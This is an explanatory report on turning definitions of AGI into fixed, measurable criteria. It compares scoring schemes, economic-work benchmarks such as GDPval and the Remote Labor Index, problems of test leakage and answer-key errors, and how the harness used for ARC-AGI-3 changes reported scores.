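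Both models scored zero on storage because the memory tests require a system to retain information between sessions. The tester gives the system a story, a face with a name, or a data-cleaning procedure, then asks about it in a new session after the equivalent of 48 hours or a week of other experience. The tester also switches off internet search and other outside tools. A model that can read a whole novel in one session still fails if it retains nothing of the book in the next.

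GPT-5's score of 57% does not mean that it has 57% of an adult's ability, because some points depend on cut-offs. Four points require a rate of invented answers below 5% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. A model that improves from 5.1% to 4.9% can gain all four, while one that improves from 60% to 6% gains none. The underlying results are therefore a better way to track progress.

Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately avoided a fixed set of questions. They describe tasks, give examples and name existing tests, though doing well on many of these tests is necessary but not sufficient to earn the points. Graders can use the best tests available at the time, and should reword questions to catch a model that has memorized the answers. This should help the definition last, since developers can train on a public question set until the scores mean little. The researchers accept that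 two graders can reach different totals, and they leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgment is reasonable. Parties to a contract would instead have to name the grader.

The standard is also higher than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. By definition, nine in ten people score below the 90th percentile on the matrices, so most would lose points for induction. Full marks in mathematics require competition problems and multivariable calculus. The researchers say that 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered all the tested areas, and that a college degree would not be enough. They publish scores for two models but none for a group of adults, so their table doesn't show what a typical graduate would score.

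In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57% score is for GPT-5, a 2025 model, so it can't be used as a score for GPT-6 Astra.

#### Whether a theory of people fits a machine

The ten domains, like any test designed for people, may not suit a machine. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that reasoning puzzles, which predict people's performance on many other tests, may not predict an AI's. They weight every domain equally because they don't know which ones matter most in a machine, and they concede that other weights could be reasonable. They also concede that their examples are specific to English and that their general knowledge questions are selective.

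Even with equal weights, the total score depends on where the researchers draw the lines between domains. They treat storing memories and retrieving them as two domains. If they had combined these into one and weighted the resulting nine domains equally, GPT-5 would have scored 61% instead of 57% on the same test results. Unequal weights allow a far wider range. GPT-5 has full marks in two domains and nothing in another, so an author who chose the weights after seeing the results could give it any total from 0% to 100%.

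### Average or minimum

A single total also lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another. A system that scores 100% in nine domains and 0% in long-term memory storage averages 90%, which sounds close to human, but it can't remember what happened yesterday. It would fail any rule that sets a minimum above zero for each domain. Hendrycks and colleagues raise this case, compare the system to a person with amnesia, and recommend publishing the scores for all ten domains alongside the total.

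Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, thinks the total itself should change. He argues that human abilities depend on one another, as reasoning depends on working memory, and that the weakest part of a complex system often limits the whole. He therefore uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent *p*. For scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the average is

((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*)/*n*)^(1/*p*).

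When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores count for more. The formula approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, gives the harmonic mean at −1, and approaches the lowest score as *p* falls without limit. Four imaginary systems illustrate the differences.

| System | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
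| Nine domains at 100%, memory at 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Nine domains at 100%, memory at 10% | 91% | 79% | 53% | 10% |
| Nine domains at 100%, memory at 50% | 95% | 93% | 91% | 50% |
| All ten domains at 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

With a threshold of 90%, the system with no memory passes only on the ordinary average. The system with memory at 50% passes on all three means, even though it fails half of the memory tests. A stricter average therefore excludes a system that fails almost completely in one domain, but not one with a moderate weakness. An author who cares about every domain should set a minimum score for each.

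Fourati prefers a summary figure that averages the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. On this measure, GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5 falls from 58% (the figure he took as its ordinary average) to 24%. He points out that 24% is much closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar visual puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. Similarly, GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a difficult reasoning test. These comparisons are weak support for his measure because they cover only two models, each on a different test, and a percentage of puzzles solved isn't in the same units as an average over ten abilities.

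The figures also depend on how zeros are treated. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one in a million. With that floor, the latest published scores for GPT-5 give a geometric mean of about 15%. With a floor of 1%, which is equally defensible, they give about 39%. Anyone who adopts such a measure has to fix the floor in advance too.

His criticism applies only to some uses of the Hendrycks score. Hendrycks and colleagues reserve the term AGI for a score of 100%, and an average can reach 100% only if every domain does, so all the rules in the table give the same result at that score. The criticism does apply when somebody quotes 57% as "more than halfway to AGI", or writes a contract with a threshold of 90% because 100% seems unreasonably strict.

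Minimums also have drawbacks. Fourati notes that the lowest score changes only when the weakest domain improves, so it is a poor guide to progress. That hardly matters for a yes-or-no trigger, but measurement error does. Suppose a system is good enough in all ten domains, but each test has an independent 5% chance of failing it through bad luck. It would pass all ten with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%, and wrongly fail about 40% of the time. Longer tests reduce this problem, as do retries in failed domains, provided the author allows them beforehand and limits their number, since unlimited retries would let a weak system pass by luck.

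### Comparing a system with a sample of people

In March 2026 another Google DeepMind group, again including Legg, proposed replacing the imagined adult with a sample of real people. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* that earlier benchmarks, including the Hendrycks score, do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with human performance.

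Their list of ten faculties draws on neuroscience and cognitive science as well as mental testing. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. Mathematics and reading are not separate faculties. The list also omits speed because it depends partly on hardware, although the researchers want testers to measure it separately. A system that gets 3 points for speed under Hendrycks's scoring would get none here.

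To evaluate a system, testers give it many tasks for each faculty, give the same tasks to a large sample of people, and then calculate what percentage of the people it beats on each faculty. The researchers want the tasks to be private, to vary in difficulty and format, and to each target a particular ability. They also want an independent body to audit the tasks and the results. The human sample should be adults with at least an upper secondary education, in proportions that match the population. They should work under the same conditions as the system, with the same instructions and tools.

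The result is a profile of ten percentiles with no overall score. The researchers say that a system below the median on any faculty would probably struggle with some real situations, and that one above the median on all ten would probably do well in many. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample, though they would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions. They do not say which of these profiles would count as AGI, so an author who adopts the framework still has to choose the threshold.

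Scoring above the median on all ten faculties is a higher standard than it sounds, because the people a system beats at memory need not be the people it beats at reasoning. If the faculties were independent, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median on all of them (0.5^10). Human abilities are positively correlated, however, and if scores followed a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of faculties, the share would be about 9%. An author who intends "as capable as a typical person" may therefore want a lower minimum, such as the 30th percentile on each faculty.

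The sample size limits how high the threshold can be. With 100 people, the 99th percentile depends on a single person's score. Even near the median, a system that beats 55 of the 100 might have a true percentile anywhere from about 45 to 65. A sample of 1,000 narrows that margin to about three points either way. Burnell and colleagues add that a model may give different answers each time it attempts a task, so testers need to repeat the tasks and report the uncertainty.

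Burnell and colleagues also differ from Hendrycks and colleagues over tools. They would test the whole system, including any tools its maker has built in, because companies often don't reveal how the parts fit together and customers use them together anyway. Hendrycks and colleagues switch off search for many of their tests, and regard heavy use of it as a way of hiding a weak memory. A product that looks up every fact could do well under the first approach and badly under the second. Both approaches can be sensible, since an employer cares whether the answer is right, while a scientist may care how much the model itself has retained. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that a history question no longer measures memory once the system can search the internet, and suggest settling such cases test by test.

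When the group published the framework, several faculties lacked good tests, especially metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. The group said it was working with academics to build private ones. Until a full set of tests is finished, a commitment based on this framework has a good procedure but no way to measure the result.

### A scale with numeric gates

Chojecki's scale of November 2025 is named after the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who ranked civilizations by the energy they could use. The scale runs from fixed office automation at Level 0 to AGI at Level 4 and superintelligence beyond. Chojecki scores a system on ten axes, including planning, memory, tool use, physical embodiment and economic output, and combines the scores in a weighted geometric mean. Each level has numeric thresholds, called gates, that a system must clear. Some gates concern how fast the system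 improves itself and whether it can maintain its abilities as its environment changes. The method of counting costs must stay fixed while a leaderboard runs.

A commitment needs numbers set before the test, but two features of the scoring call for care. First, under a geometric mean, a highly capable program with no body might score zero overall, because a zero for embodiment makes the whole score zero unless the rules add a floor. Second, Chojecki scores each raw result by its position between a lower anchor, such as a well-tuned language model, and an upper one, such as a team of experts. With anchors at 40 and 80, a raw result of 60 becomes 0.5. If a better language model later raises the lower anchor to 50, the same result becomes 0.33. A system could therefore lose its level without getting any worse, so the anchors should carry a date.

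*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) describes a criterion under which a system's worst result in each family of tests must clear that family's threshold. The AGI level also requires sustained self-improvement without human help, so a system could match people in every family and still not qualify.

### What to fix beforehand

An author who borrows one of these scales has to fill in whatever its creators left open.

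| Scale | Tasks | Weights | Reference group | Rule for combining results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Not chosen | Not given | Adults with the relevant skill | "Most" tasks at the level's percentile |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Described, with examples; graders choose the tests | 10% for each domain | A highly proficient, well-educated adult | Sum, with AGI at 100% |
| Burnell and colleagues | Private sets, some still to be built | None across faculties | A representative sample of adults with upper secondary education | Ten separate percentiles, with no threshold for AGI |
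| Chojecki | Families of tests for autonomous work | Set for each axis | Anchors such as a tuned model and an expert team | Weighted geometric mean, with gates for each level |

OpenAI's levels are missing from the table because the published descriptions specify none of these things.

The author should name the exact version of the tasks, or name the people who will write them and the date by which they must finish. The same applies to the weights and the boundaries between domains. The author must also state how the reference group will be recruited and how many people it needs at a minimum. Finally, the author must choose between an average and a minimum score, and state the threshold and the number of attempts.

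A criterion that does this might read: "On tasks that the testing body has written and sealed by 1 March, the system as sold, including its built-in tools, scores above the median of 1,000 adults with upper secondary education on each of the ten faculties, on its first attempt. The adults have access to the same tools." Small changes to this wording would change the verdict. Replacing "on each of" with "on average across" would allow a system to pass with perfect scores on nine faculties and no memory. If "adults with upper secondary education" became "adults who practise the skill for a living", a system that passed the original test easily might fail on most of the tasks.

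## Setting the criterion as economically valuable work

The natural starting point for an economic criterion is the definition in OpenAI's charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". However, heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the company now puts less weight on AGI in its statement of principles.

Such a criterion has a practical advantage over a list of mental abilities, because governments already collect data on work. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes wages for more than 800 occupations, so an author can weight occupations using figures from people with no stake in the argument about AI. But the charter gives no weights, and someone must decide what nearly every word of its definition means before anyone can apply it.

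### Turning the words into choices

"Work" could mean everything people do for pay, or only what they can do at a computer. OpenAI's definition isn't limited to computer work, so on a plain reading it includes roofing and nursing. A definition that is limited to computer work needs a rule for jobs that are only partly digital. For *GDPval*, a benchmark built at OpenAI, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had a language model label each task in an occupation as digital or not. They treated the occupation as digital if at least 60% of its tasks were, weighted by factors such as importance and frequency. This rule excludes a job that is 59% digital but counts all the wages from one that is 61% digital, including wages for the 39% that isn't.

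"Most" presumably means more than half, but it could be half of the wages, the hours or the number of tasks. The choice can reverse a ranking. On the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a test made up of freelance projects, Grok 4 completed 2.1% of the projects and GPT-5 completed 1.7%. But the projects GPT-5 completed were worth $1,180, while Grok 4's were worth $858. The required share is also open to argument. Marcus recalls, without being certain, that OpenAI once suggested 80%.

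The word "outperform" leaves unclear how to count ties. In GDPval, experts compare a model's work with a professional's. Brand and Burnham (2026) report in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that one version of GPT-5.2 won 50% of these comparisons, tied 21% and lost the rest. It therefore did at least as well as the professional in 71% of comparisons, but better in only half.

An overall win rate also doesn't show the share of occupations in which a system outperforms people. A system that wins 60% of comparisons across ten equally important occupations could outperform people in all ten, by winning 60% in each, or in only four, by winning every comparison in those four and a third in each of the others. An author who means "most occupations" should count the occupations in which the system outperforms people, and test it on enough tasks in each. A system whose true win rate is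 40% has about a 32% chance of winning a majority of five tasks, and about a 10% chance of winning a majority of 30. GDPval has 30 tasks per occupation, of which five are public.

For their comparison group, Patwardhan and colleagues recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience and a record of promotion, so a system could lose to them and still beat the typical worker in the same job. Their graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so another panel might reverse a close result.

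The criterion must also define "highly autonomous" by specifying who writes the instructions and whether a person may correct the work before it is judged. In GDPval, a professional supplies a full brief and the system gets no corrections afterwards. In many jobs, though, much of the work is deciding what the brief should be.

### How one system can pass and fail

Suppose, for illustration, that computer-based work makes up 35% of the wage bill and that a system outperforms people on 60% of that work, measured by wages. The system then covers 0.35 × 0.60 = 21% of all work, which is well short of "most". If only computer-based work counts, it covers 60% and meets the criterion.

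A system that outperformed people at every computer-based task would still cover only 35% of all work, so under the broad reading AGI also requires machines that do physical work.

The narrow reading depends on what the test leaves out. Suppose a fifth of computer-based work is meetings and negotiations, which the test excludes and the system can't do. Winning on 60% of the rest then amounts to 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of computer-based work, so the system fails after all.

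GDPval's real coverage is similar in size. Workers in its 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year of the roughly $10 trillion in total American wages. A system that outperformed people at everything in those occupations would still cover less than a third of total wages.

### The tests that come nearest

To build GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US output and chose the predominantly digital occupations with the largest total pay in each, using May 2024 wages. Professionals wrote 1,320 tasks drawn from their own work, such as preparing a quote for a customer. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average. Graders from the same occupation rank unlabelled work, though Grok's outputs occasionally identified it by name. In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons with professionals' work on the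 220 public tasks. Brand and Burnham report that by February 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, including 60% outright wins, so the best system was already outperforming experienced professionals on these tasks.

The Remote Labor Index has 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already completed for clients. The projects include product animations, floor plans and data analysis, and took people 29 hours on average. Three evaluators compare an AI system's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI system's work. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that involves a team or contact with the client, so even a score of 100% would not show that a system can do all remote work.

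The best score at launch in October 2025 was 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* both give 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, dates the update to July 2026 but gives 16.1%. The testing conditions also improved. Early systems had one hour per project and little suitable software, while newer ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent to criticise drafts. Some of the increase therefore comes from the setup, and a criterion that fixed only the projects would have counted that part too.

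The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge, which scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, compared with 6.25% from the human evaluators. In one project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right software to notice this, and AI judges still do that badly.

*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) tests a narrower kind of work, moving information correctly between business applications. Both authors work at Zapier, which sells software for this purpose. The benchmark has 600 public tasks and at least as many private ones, in sales, marketing, operations, support, finance and human resources. A script checks whether the right data ended up in the right places and gives no partial credit. The best model scored 9.9% in April 2026. According to AGI Society,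 OpenAI was reporting 41.4% for GPT-6 Astra by September.

That doesn't mean Astra can do 41% of office automation, because Shepard and Salimans started from workflows that customers had complained about and made tasks harder when models solved them too easily. Two "AutomationBench scores" can also come from different questions, since the official ranking uses the private tasks and *AssetForge* (2026) reports results on the public ones.

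*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) has the widest range, with 1,490 tasks in 55 fields of digital work, based on projects that experts had completed. Sun, Han and colleagues count 16 of these fields in GDPval and 14 in the Remote Labor Index. They grade the work with scripts wherever they can, so they reject a request to design a game with monsters but accept one to reproduce an existing game. This makes the scores repeatable but excludes work whose quality is a matter of taste or judgment.

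In June 2026 the best system fully completed 24% of the public tasks and averaged about 42% with partial credit. AGI Society gives OpenAI's figure for Astra as 59.3% without specifying whether it includes partial credit, so the improvement could be very large or fairly modest.

| Test | Sample | Graders | What the score counts | Newest top score found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320 tasks, 44 occupations | Experts in the occupation | Wins and ties against a professional | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026) |
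| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects | Three human evaluators | Projects a client would accept | 15.8% (Fable 5, July 2026) |
| AutomationBench | 600 public tasks, 600 or more private | Scripts | Tasks with every check passed | 41.4% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| Agents' Last Exam | 1,490 tasks, 55 fields | Mostly scripts | Full passes, or average credit | 59.3% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

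The published results for AutomationBench and Agents' Last Exam list only AI systems. Without a human score on the same tasks, nobody can tell whether 41% or 59% outperforms people. None of the four headline scores is weighted by wages, either. This matters because, according to *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026), developers' benchmarks concentrate on different kinds of work from those that account for most labour and economic value. An author who means "most of the wage bill" has to reweight the results by occupation and state how to treat occupations for which the benchmark has no tasks.

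### Why scores drop on whole projects

GPT-5.2 won or tied 71% of comparisons on GDPval at its highest effort setting, but completed only 2.5% of the Remote Labor Index at a medium setting. The difference in settings can't plausibly explain a gap that large.

Systems do well on short tasks partly because they are given detailed instructions. *DAYJOB* (2026) notes that graders rated 89% of GDPval's public tasks as well specified. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. On AutomationBench, small models such as Haiku scored around 80–100% when they had a sheet of hints about which functions to call, although they still had to find the values themselves. Without hints, Haiku 4.5 scored 1.5% on the leaderboard. The leaderboard tasks are somewhat harder, but much of the difficulty evidently lies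 in finding out what to do.

However, the briefs in the Remote Labor Index also contain everything a worker needs, so unclear instructions don't explain its low scores. Its freelance projects call for video, audio and 3D models, which current systems handle less well than the research and writing that make up most of GDPval.

Whole projects also have more parts that can go wrong. If a project has 20 parts and a system has an independent 95% chance of getting each one right, it will get all of them right only about 36% of the time (0.95^20). A grader who gives partial credit would score the same work at 95% on average, but a client who receives a video without its last scene may well refuse to pay for any of it.

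The time a task takes people is, by itself, a poor predictor of whether a model can do it. On GDPval, models win less often on tasks that take people longer, but the Center for AI Safety found no such decline on the Remote Labor Index. Models can finish some long jobs, such as digital art, in minutes, but can fail to transcribe a piece of music. Someone setting a criterion therefore can't assume that a system that passes on two-day projects will also pass on two-hour ones.

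### Objections to an economic criterion

One objection is that doing well on a test is not the same as doing the job in the economy, where employers are still hiring. Scripps News' *Remote jobs are booming again. Here's where the openings are* (2026) reports that remote job postings rose 33% in the third quarter of 2026, though this is weak evidence because postings can rise for reasons unrelated to AI. The reply to the objection is that OpenAI's definition is about ability. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, so a criterion based on adoption would be met late. It would also depend on regulation and habit.

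The objection is stronger when it concerns work that the test leaves out, such as checking. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that an expert needs 404 minutes to do an average public task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. GPT-5 produced its attempt in about 4.5 minutes and won 39% of the time. If the expert redoes every task that the model doesn't win, the expected time is

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes.

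GPT-5 alone was about 90 times as fast as the expert, but an expert working with it was only 1.12 times as fast as one working alone. Even a model that always won would make the work only about 3.6 times as fast if someone still had to check everything. Brand and Burnham expect top scores on such tests to shift people's time towards delegating and verifying, without replacing whole jobs. A criterion for job replacement should test complete jobs, including the checking.

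Marcus objects that companies could replace every job with a separate specialised system, none of which would be general. The charter seems to allow this, because it uses the plural "systems". Results from AutomationBench show how much combining systems can add. In April, Opus 4.7 passed 9.9% of the tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 9.6%, but Gemini failed 71% of the tasks that Opus passed. Together they would pass about 16.6%, if someone knew which model to use for each task.

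Mazeika and colleagues reply that calculators replaced human calculators but could not do the jobs those people moved into, whereas an AI that could do all current remote work "without overfitting" would probably have the general skills to learn new jobs as they arose. This is persuasive if the system hasn't learned the jobs one by one, but a high score alone can't show that. An author who cares about generality can require one system, with the same model and harness throughout, and include occupations that the testers reveal only after the developer has submitted the system. If the author cares only about the effect on employment, a collection of specialised systems is acceptable, but the author should not call the result general intelligence.

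The set of valuable tasks also changes as AI takes some of them over. Suppose that one kind of work accounts for $60 of every $100 that employers spend, and that AI does all of it and cuts its price by 90%. Spending on it falls to $6. If the other $40 stays the same, the AI's share of valuable work drops from 60% to about 13%, although it still does the same work. A criterion that weights work by current prices therefore becomes harder to meet as AI succeeds.

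Statisticians deal with a similar problem in price indexes by pricing a fixed basket of goods. Mazeika and colleagues similarly track how far AI lowers the cost of a fixed set of projects. A criterion can fix the occupations, tasks and wages of a base year, such as 2024, so that the system in the example stays at 60%. But a 2024 basket contains none of the jobs invented later. If the commitment is meant to last ten years, its author can require a separate result for new occupations and decide in advance whether a system that fails on them still passes.

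## Keeping a test valid until it is needed

An author who names a test today may wait years for a system to pass it, and by then a pass may be much weaker evidence. Leading systems may all score near the top. Questions and answers may have leaked into training data, or developers may have trained their systems on very similar tasks. The answer key may also have contained errors from the start.

Saturation by itself does little harm to a yes-or-no criterion, since whoever sets a threshold expects systems to reach it one day. It matters more if systems reach it in a way the author didn't foresee, such as by memorising leaked answers. If a system has memorised the answers to a fraction *c* of the questions and can solve a fraction *t* of the rest, it will score *c* + (1 − *c*)*t*. A system that would otherwise score 70% therefore scores 80% if it has memorised a third of the answers.

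### Humanity's Last Exam

In early 2025 the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. Scale AI says it was designed to be the last academic exam of its kind for AI. As the University of Sydney (2026) explains, the makers tried every question on leading models and rejected any that a model could answer, so the first scores were bound to be low. GPT-4o scored 2.7%, and the best model, OpenAI's o1, scored 8%.

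The scores rose within weeks. Fortune (2025) reported 26% for OpenAI's research agent that February. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* gives 48.4% for Google's Gemini 3 in early 2026, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives 74.2% for Fable 5.2 in November. The 74.2% was achieved with tools and the 8% without, so the models themselves improved somewhat less than the scores suggest.

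Some of the remaining gap comes from errors in the exam's answer key. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 of the exam's physics questions and found that 16 had reference answers that were wrong or physically impossible. A perfect physicist would score about 84% on that set. No system could meet a 90% criterion by working out the answers, and one that did meet it would probably have seen the answer key. The sample covers only text questions that need several steps of physical reasoning, so the 16% error rate shouldn't be applied to the whole exam.

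The makers' method of choosing questions probably let in more errors. When a model correctly answers a question whose key is wrong, the grader marks the answer wrong, and the question is kept as one that "AI can't answer". Suppose that 3% of the submitted questions have wrong keys and that models solve 80% of the rest. The share of kept questions with wrong keys is then 0.03/(0.03 + 0.97 × 0.2), or about 13%. Expert reviewers can catch some of these, but any test that selects for difficulty needs more careful review than an ordinary one.

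The makers have revised the exam more than once. Scale AI describes an audit that removed questions whose answers were easy to find on the web and replaced some of them from a backup pool. A refined version with 1,000 questions, HLE-Diamond, followed in 2026. That October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first on HLE-Diamond, with 68% overall, 78% on the reasoning questions and 58% on the knowledge questions.

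These repairs improve the exam but cause problems for anyone who committed to the old version. GPT-6 Astra scored 64% on HLE-Diamond, while AGI Society lists it at 57.2%, with tools, on Humanity's Last Exam. If a commitment to "60% on Humanity's Last Exam" hadn't named a version, one side could have cited the first score to argue that the threshold was met, and the other could have cited the second to argue that it wasn't.

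Changing a test can also reverse a ranking, so the outcome of a bet on a live index depends partly on how its publisher revises it. Artificial Analysis combines several tests into an index, on which Astra scored five points below Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at Astra's launch. An interim update (Artificial Analysis, 2026) then dropped GPQA Diamond, a science test that leading models had saturated, and a larger revision followed in October. The revised index placed Astra second and Fable 5.1 outside the top three. The firm says it had held back updates to keep the index stable through major launches, but went ahead because models were improving so quickly.

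### The ARC-AGI series

François Chollet introduced the first version, ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every task has its own rule, so remembering old tasks shouldn't help. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private tasks by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did badly for years, until developers built models that reason at length before answering. In 2024, competitors reached 53.5% with systems that kept training on each task's examples during the test.

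ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the grids but combined several rules or steps in one task, so people needed about 300 seconds per task instead of 30. ARC Prize found that OpenAI's o3, at a medium setting, solved 53% of ARC-AGI-1 and about 3% of ARC-AGI-2. Many 2025 competitors used what *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) calls refinement loops, in which a system repeatedly improves a program for a single task. The winners also generated their own practice tasks.

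Sealed questions did not fully protect either version. A developer can have a model invent millions of tasks in the same style, solve them, check the solutions and train on the correct ones. The foundation believes that something like this happened with leading models, intentionally or not. It cites the reasoning of Gemini 3 Deep Think, which referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colour code used in ARC tasks, even though the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC or colours. The model had evidently been trained on ARC data, but how much this raised its score is unknown.

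The foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, partly for this reason and partly to test new abilities. It consists of 135 small turn-based games on a 64 × 64 grid. The player gets no instructions and has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to win. Only 25 of the games are public, and the private ones are deliberately harder and different in kind.

The score depends on efficiency. If people need *h* actions to finish a level and the system needs *a*, the system scores (*h*/*a*)² on that level, with a cap, and later levels count for more. A system that takes twice as many actions as people scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. A system could score 62.7% by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than people need, or by matching people on some levels and failing the rest, so the score is not the share of games it solved.

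Ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered a game for inclusion if at least two of them finished it. The human figure for each level comes only from people who completed that level, so a score of 100%, or "human level", is well above what a typical person would get. OpenAI estimates that a typical person would score 48% on the public games.

| Date | Version | Score | System |
|---|---|---|---|
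| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | About 20% | Best of 913 competition teams |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | 53.5% | Competition entry |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 24% | Best of 1,455 competition teams |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | 7.8% | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% or 99.9% | GPT-6 Astra, depending on the harness |

The competition entries ran under tighter limits than the commercial models, so the rows aren't directly comparable. Still, ARC-AGI-1 remained useful for about five years, while scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost zero to nearly full marks in six months. The early results gave little sign of that rise. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two models released after the launch.

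### Whether a planned successor moves the goalposts

A critic can describe this history as organised goalpost-moving, in which the keepers release a harder test whenever machines do well and AGI stays one version away. The keepers can answer part of this criticism well, because the foundation's technical report, published months before Astra, already called the gap between AI and human-level intelligence "definitionally a moving target" that makes new versions necessary. The warning that saturation would not prove AGI also dates from the launch, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which does not claim that Astra is AGI.

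ARC Prize also prominently reported a result that contradicted its staff's prediction that machines would still need more actions than people even when they solved a game. With the more generous harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize wrote that Astra had cleared the bar, which suggests that it was not changing its standard to avoid that conclusion.

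A low score on a test like this counts against a claim of generality, while a high score only removes one objection. That is reasonable for research, but it makes the ARC series useless as a criterion on its own, because no score would ever count as success. A sceptic who promised to accept AGI once researchers stopped adding tests to the series could put off conceding forever.

Replacing leaked puzzles with fresh ones that test the same ability maintains a test, but adding an ability changes the claim being tested. ARC-AGI-3 did both. ARC Prize is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI. Yet it defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and very few humans could pass a test of improving AI systems. Such a test might be well worth having, but it would require more than the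 definition does, unless ARC Prize also kept its rule that ordinary people can solve the tasks.

Someone who wants to use a series of tests in a commitment can add a stopping rule in advance, such as "We will accept the claim if, on two new versions in a row, a system reaches the human baseline within three months of release." The evidence is then how quickly systems reach the human baseline on new tests. A developer can't easily prepare for a version that nobody has written yet, and the sceptic has to concede if a system meets the condition.

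### Fixing the test conditions

In July 2026 OpenAI looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did badly at simple games. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the problem to the official harness. After each move the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game afresh from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old material instead of losing it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

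The foundation had a good reason to use such a bare harness. A harness built at Duke University had raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another, and the foundation concluded that hand-made strategies show the skill of whoever made them. At launch, it said the official ranking would use no special harness. OpenAI's settings differ because they contain nothing about the games and OpenAI uses them in its own products. But OpenAI went looking for them after a disappointing score, and companies have less reason to look for faults in a harness that raises their scores.

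Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter for the same reason. The standard harness carries forward only the notes a model writes, while the adapter keeps the model's reasoning. The harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none", while its scores with the standard harness ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. ARC Prize will now publish both kinds of result and label each one.

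Many reports then compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet had made this comparison itself, and gives the like-for-like figures as 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still an eightfold increase.

A commitment should therefore specify:

- **The harness.** Give its name and version, say whether the developer may supply its own, and say what it preserves between requests.
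- **The tools.** In a third harness, Astra could run code, and it wrote its own maze solver and combat planner. The people in the human baseline had no such help.
- **The cost limit.** Astra's six runs with the standard harness cost between $26,000 and $50,000 each, and its six with the adapter cost between $17,000 and $24,000. A limit of $25,000 would have excluded every run of the first kind and allowed every run of the second.
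- **The number of attempts.** Say whether the first, the average or the best result counts. Astra's 99.9% was the best of six settings with the adapter, although the other five all gave at least 96.7%.
- **Who runs the test.** Name the tester, and say when a published figure becomes final.

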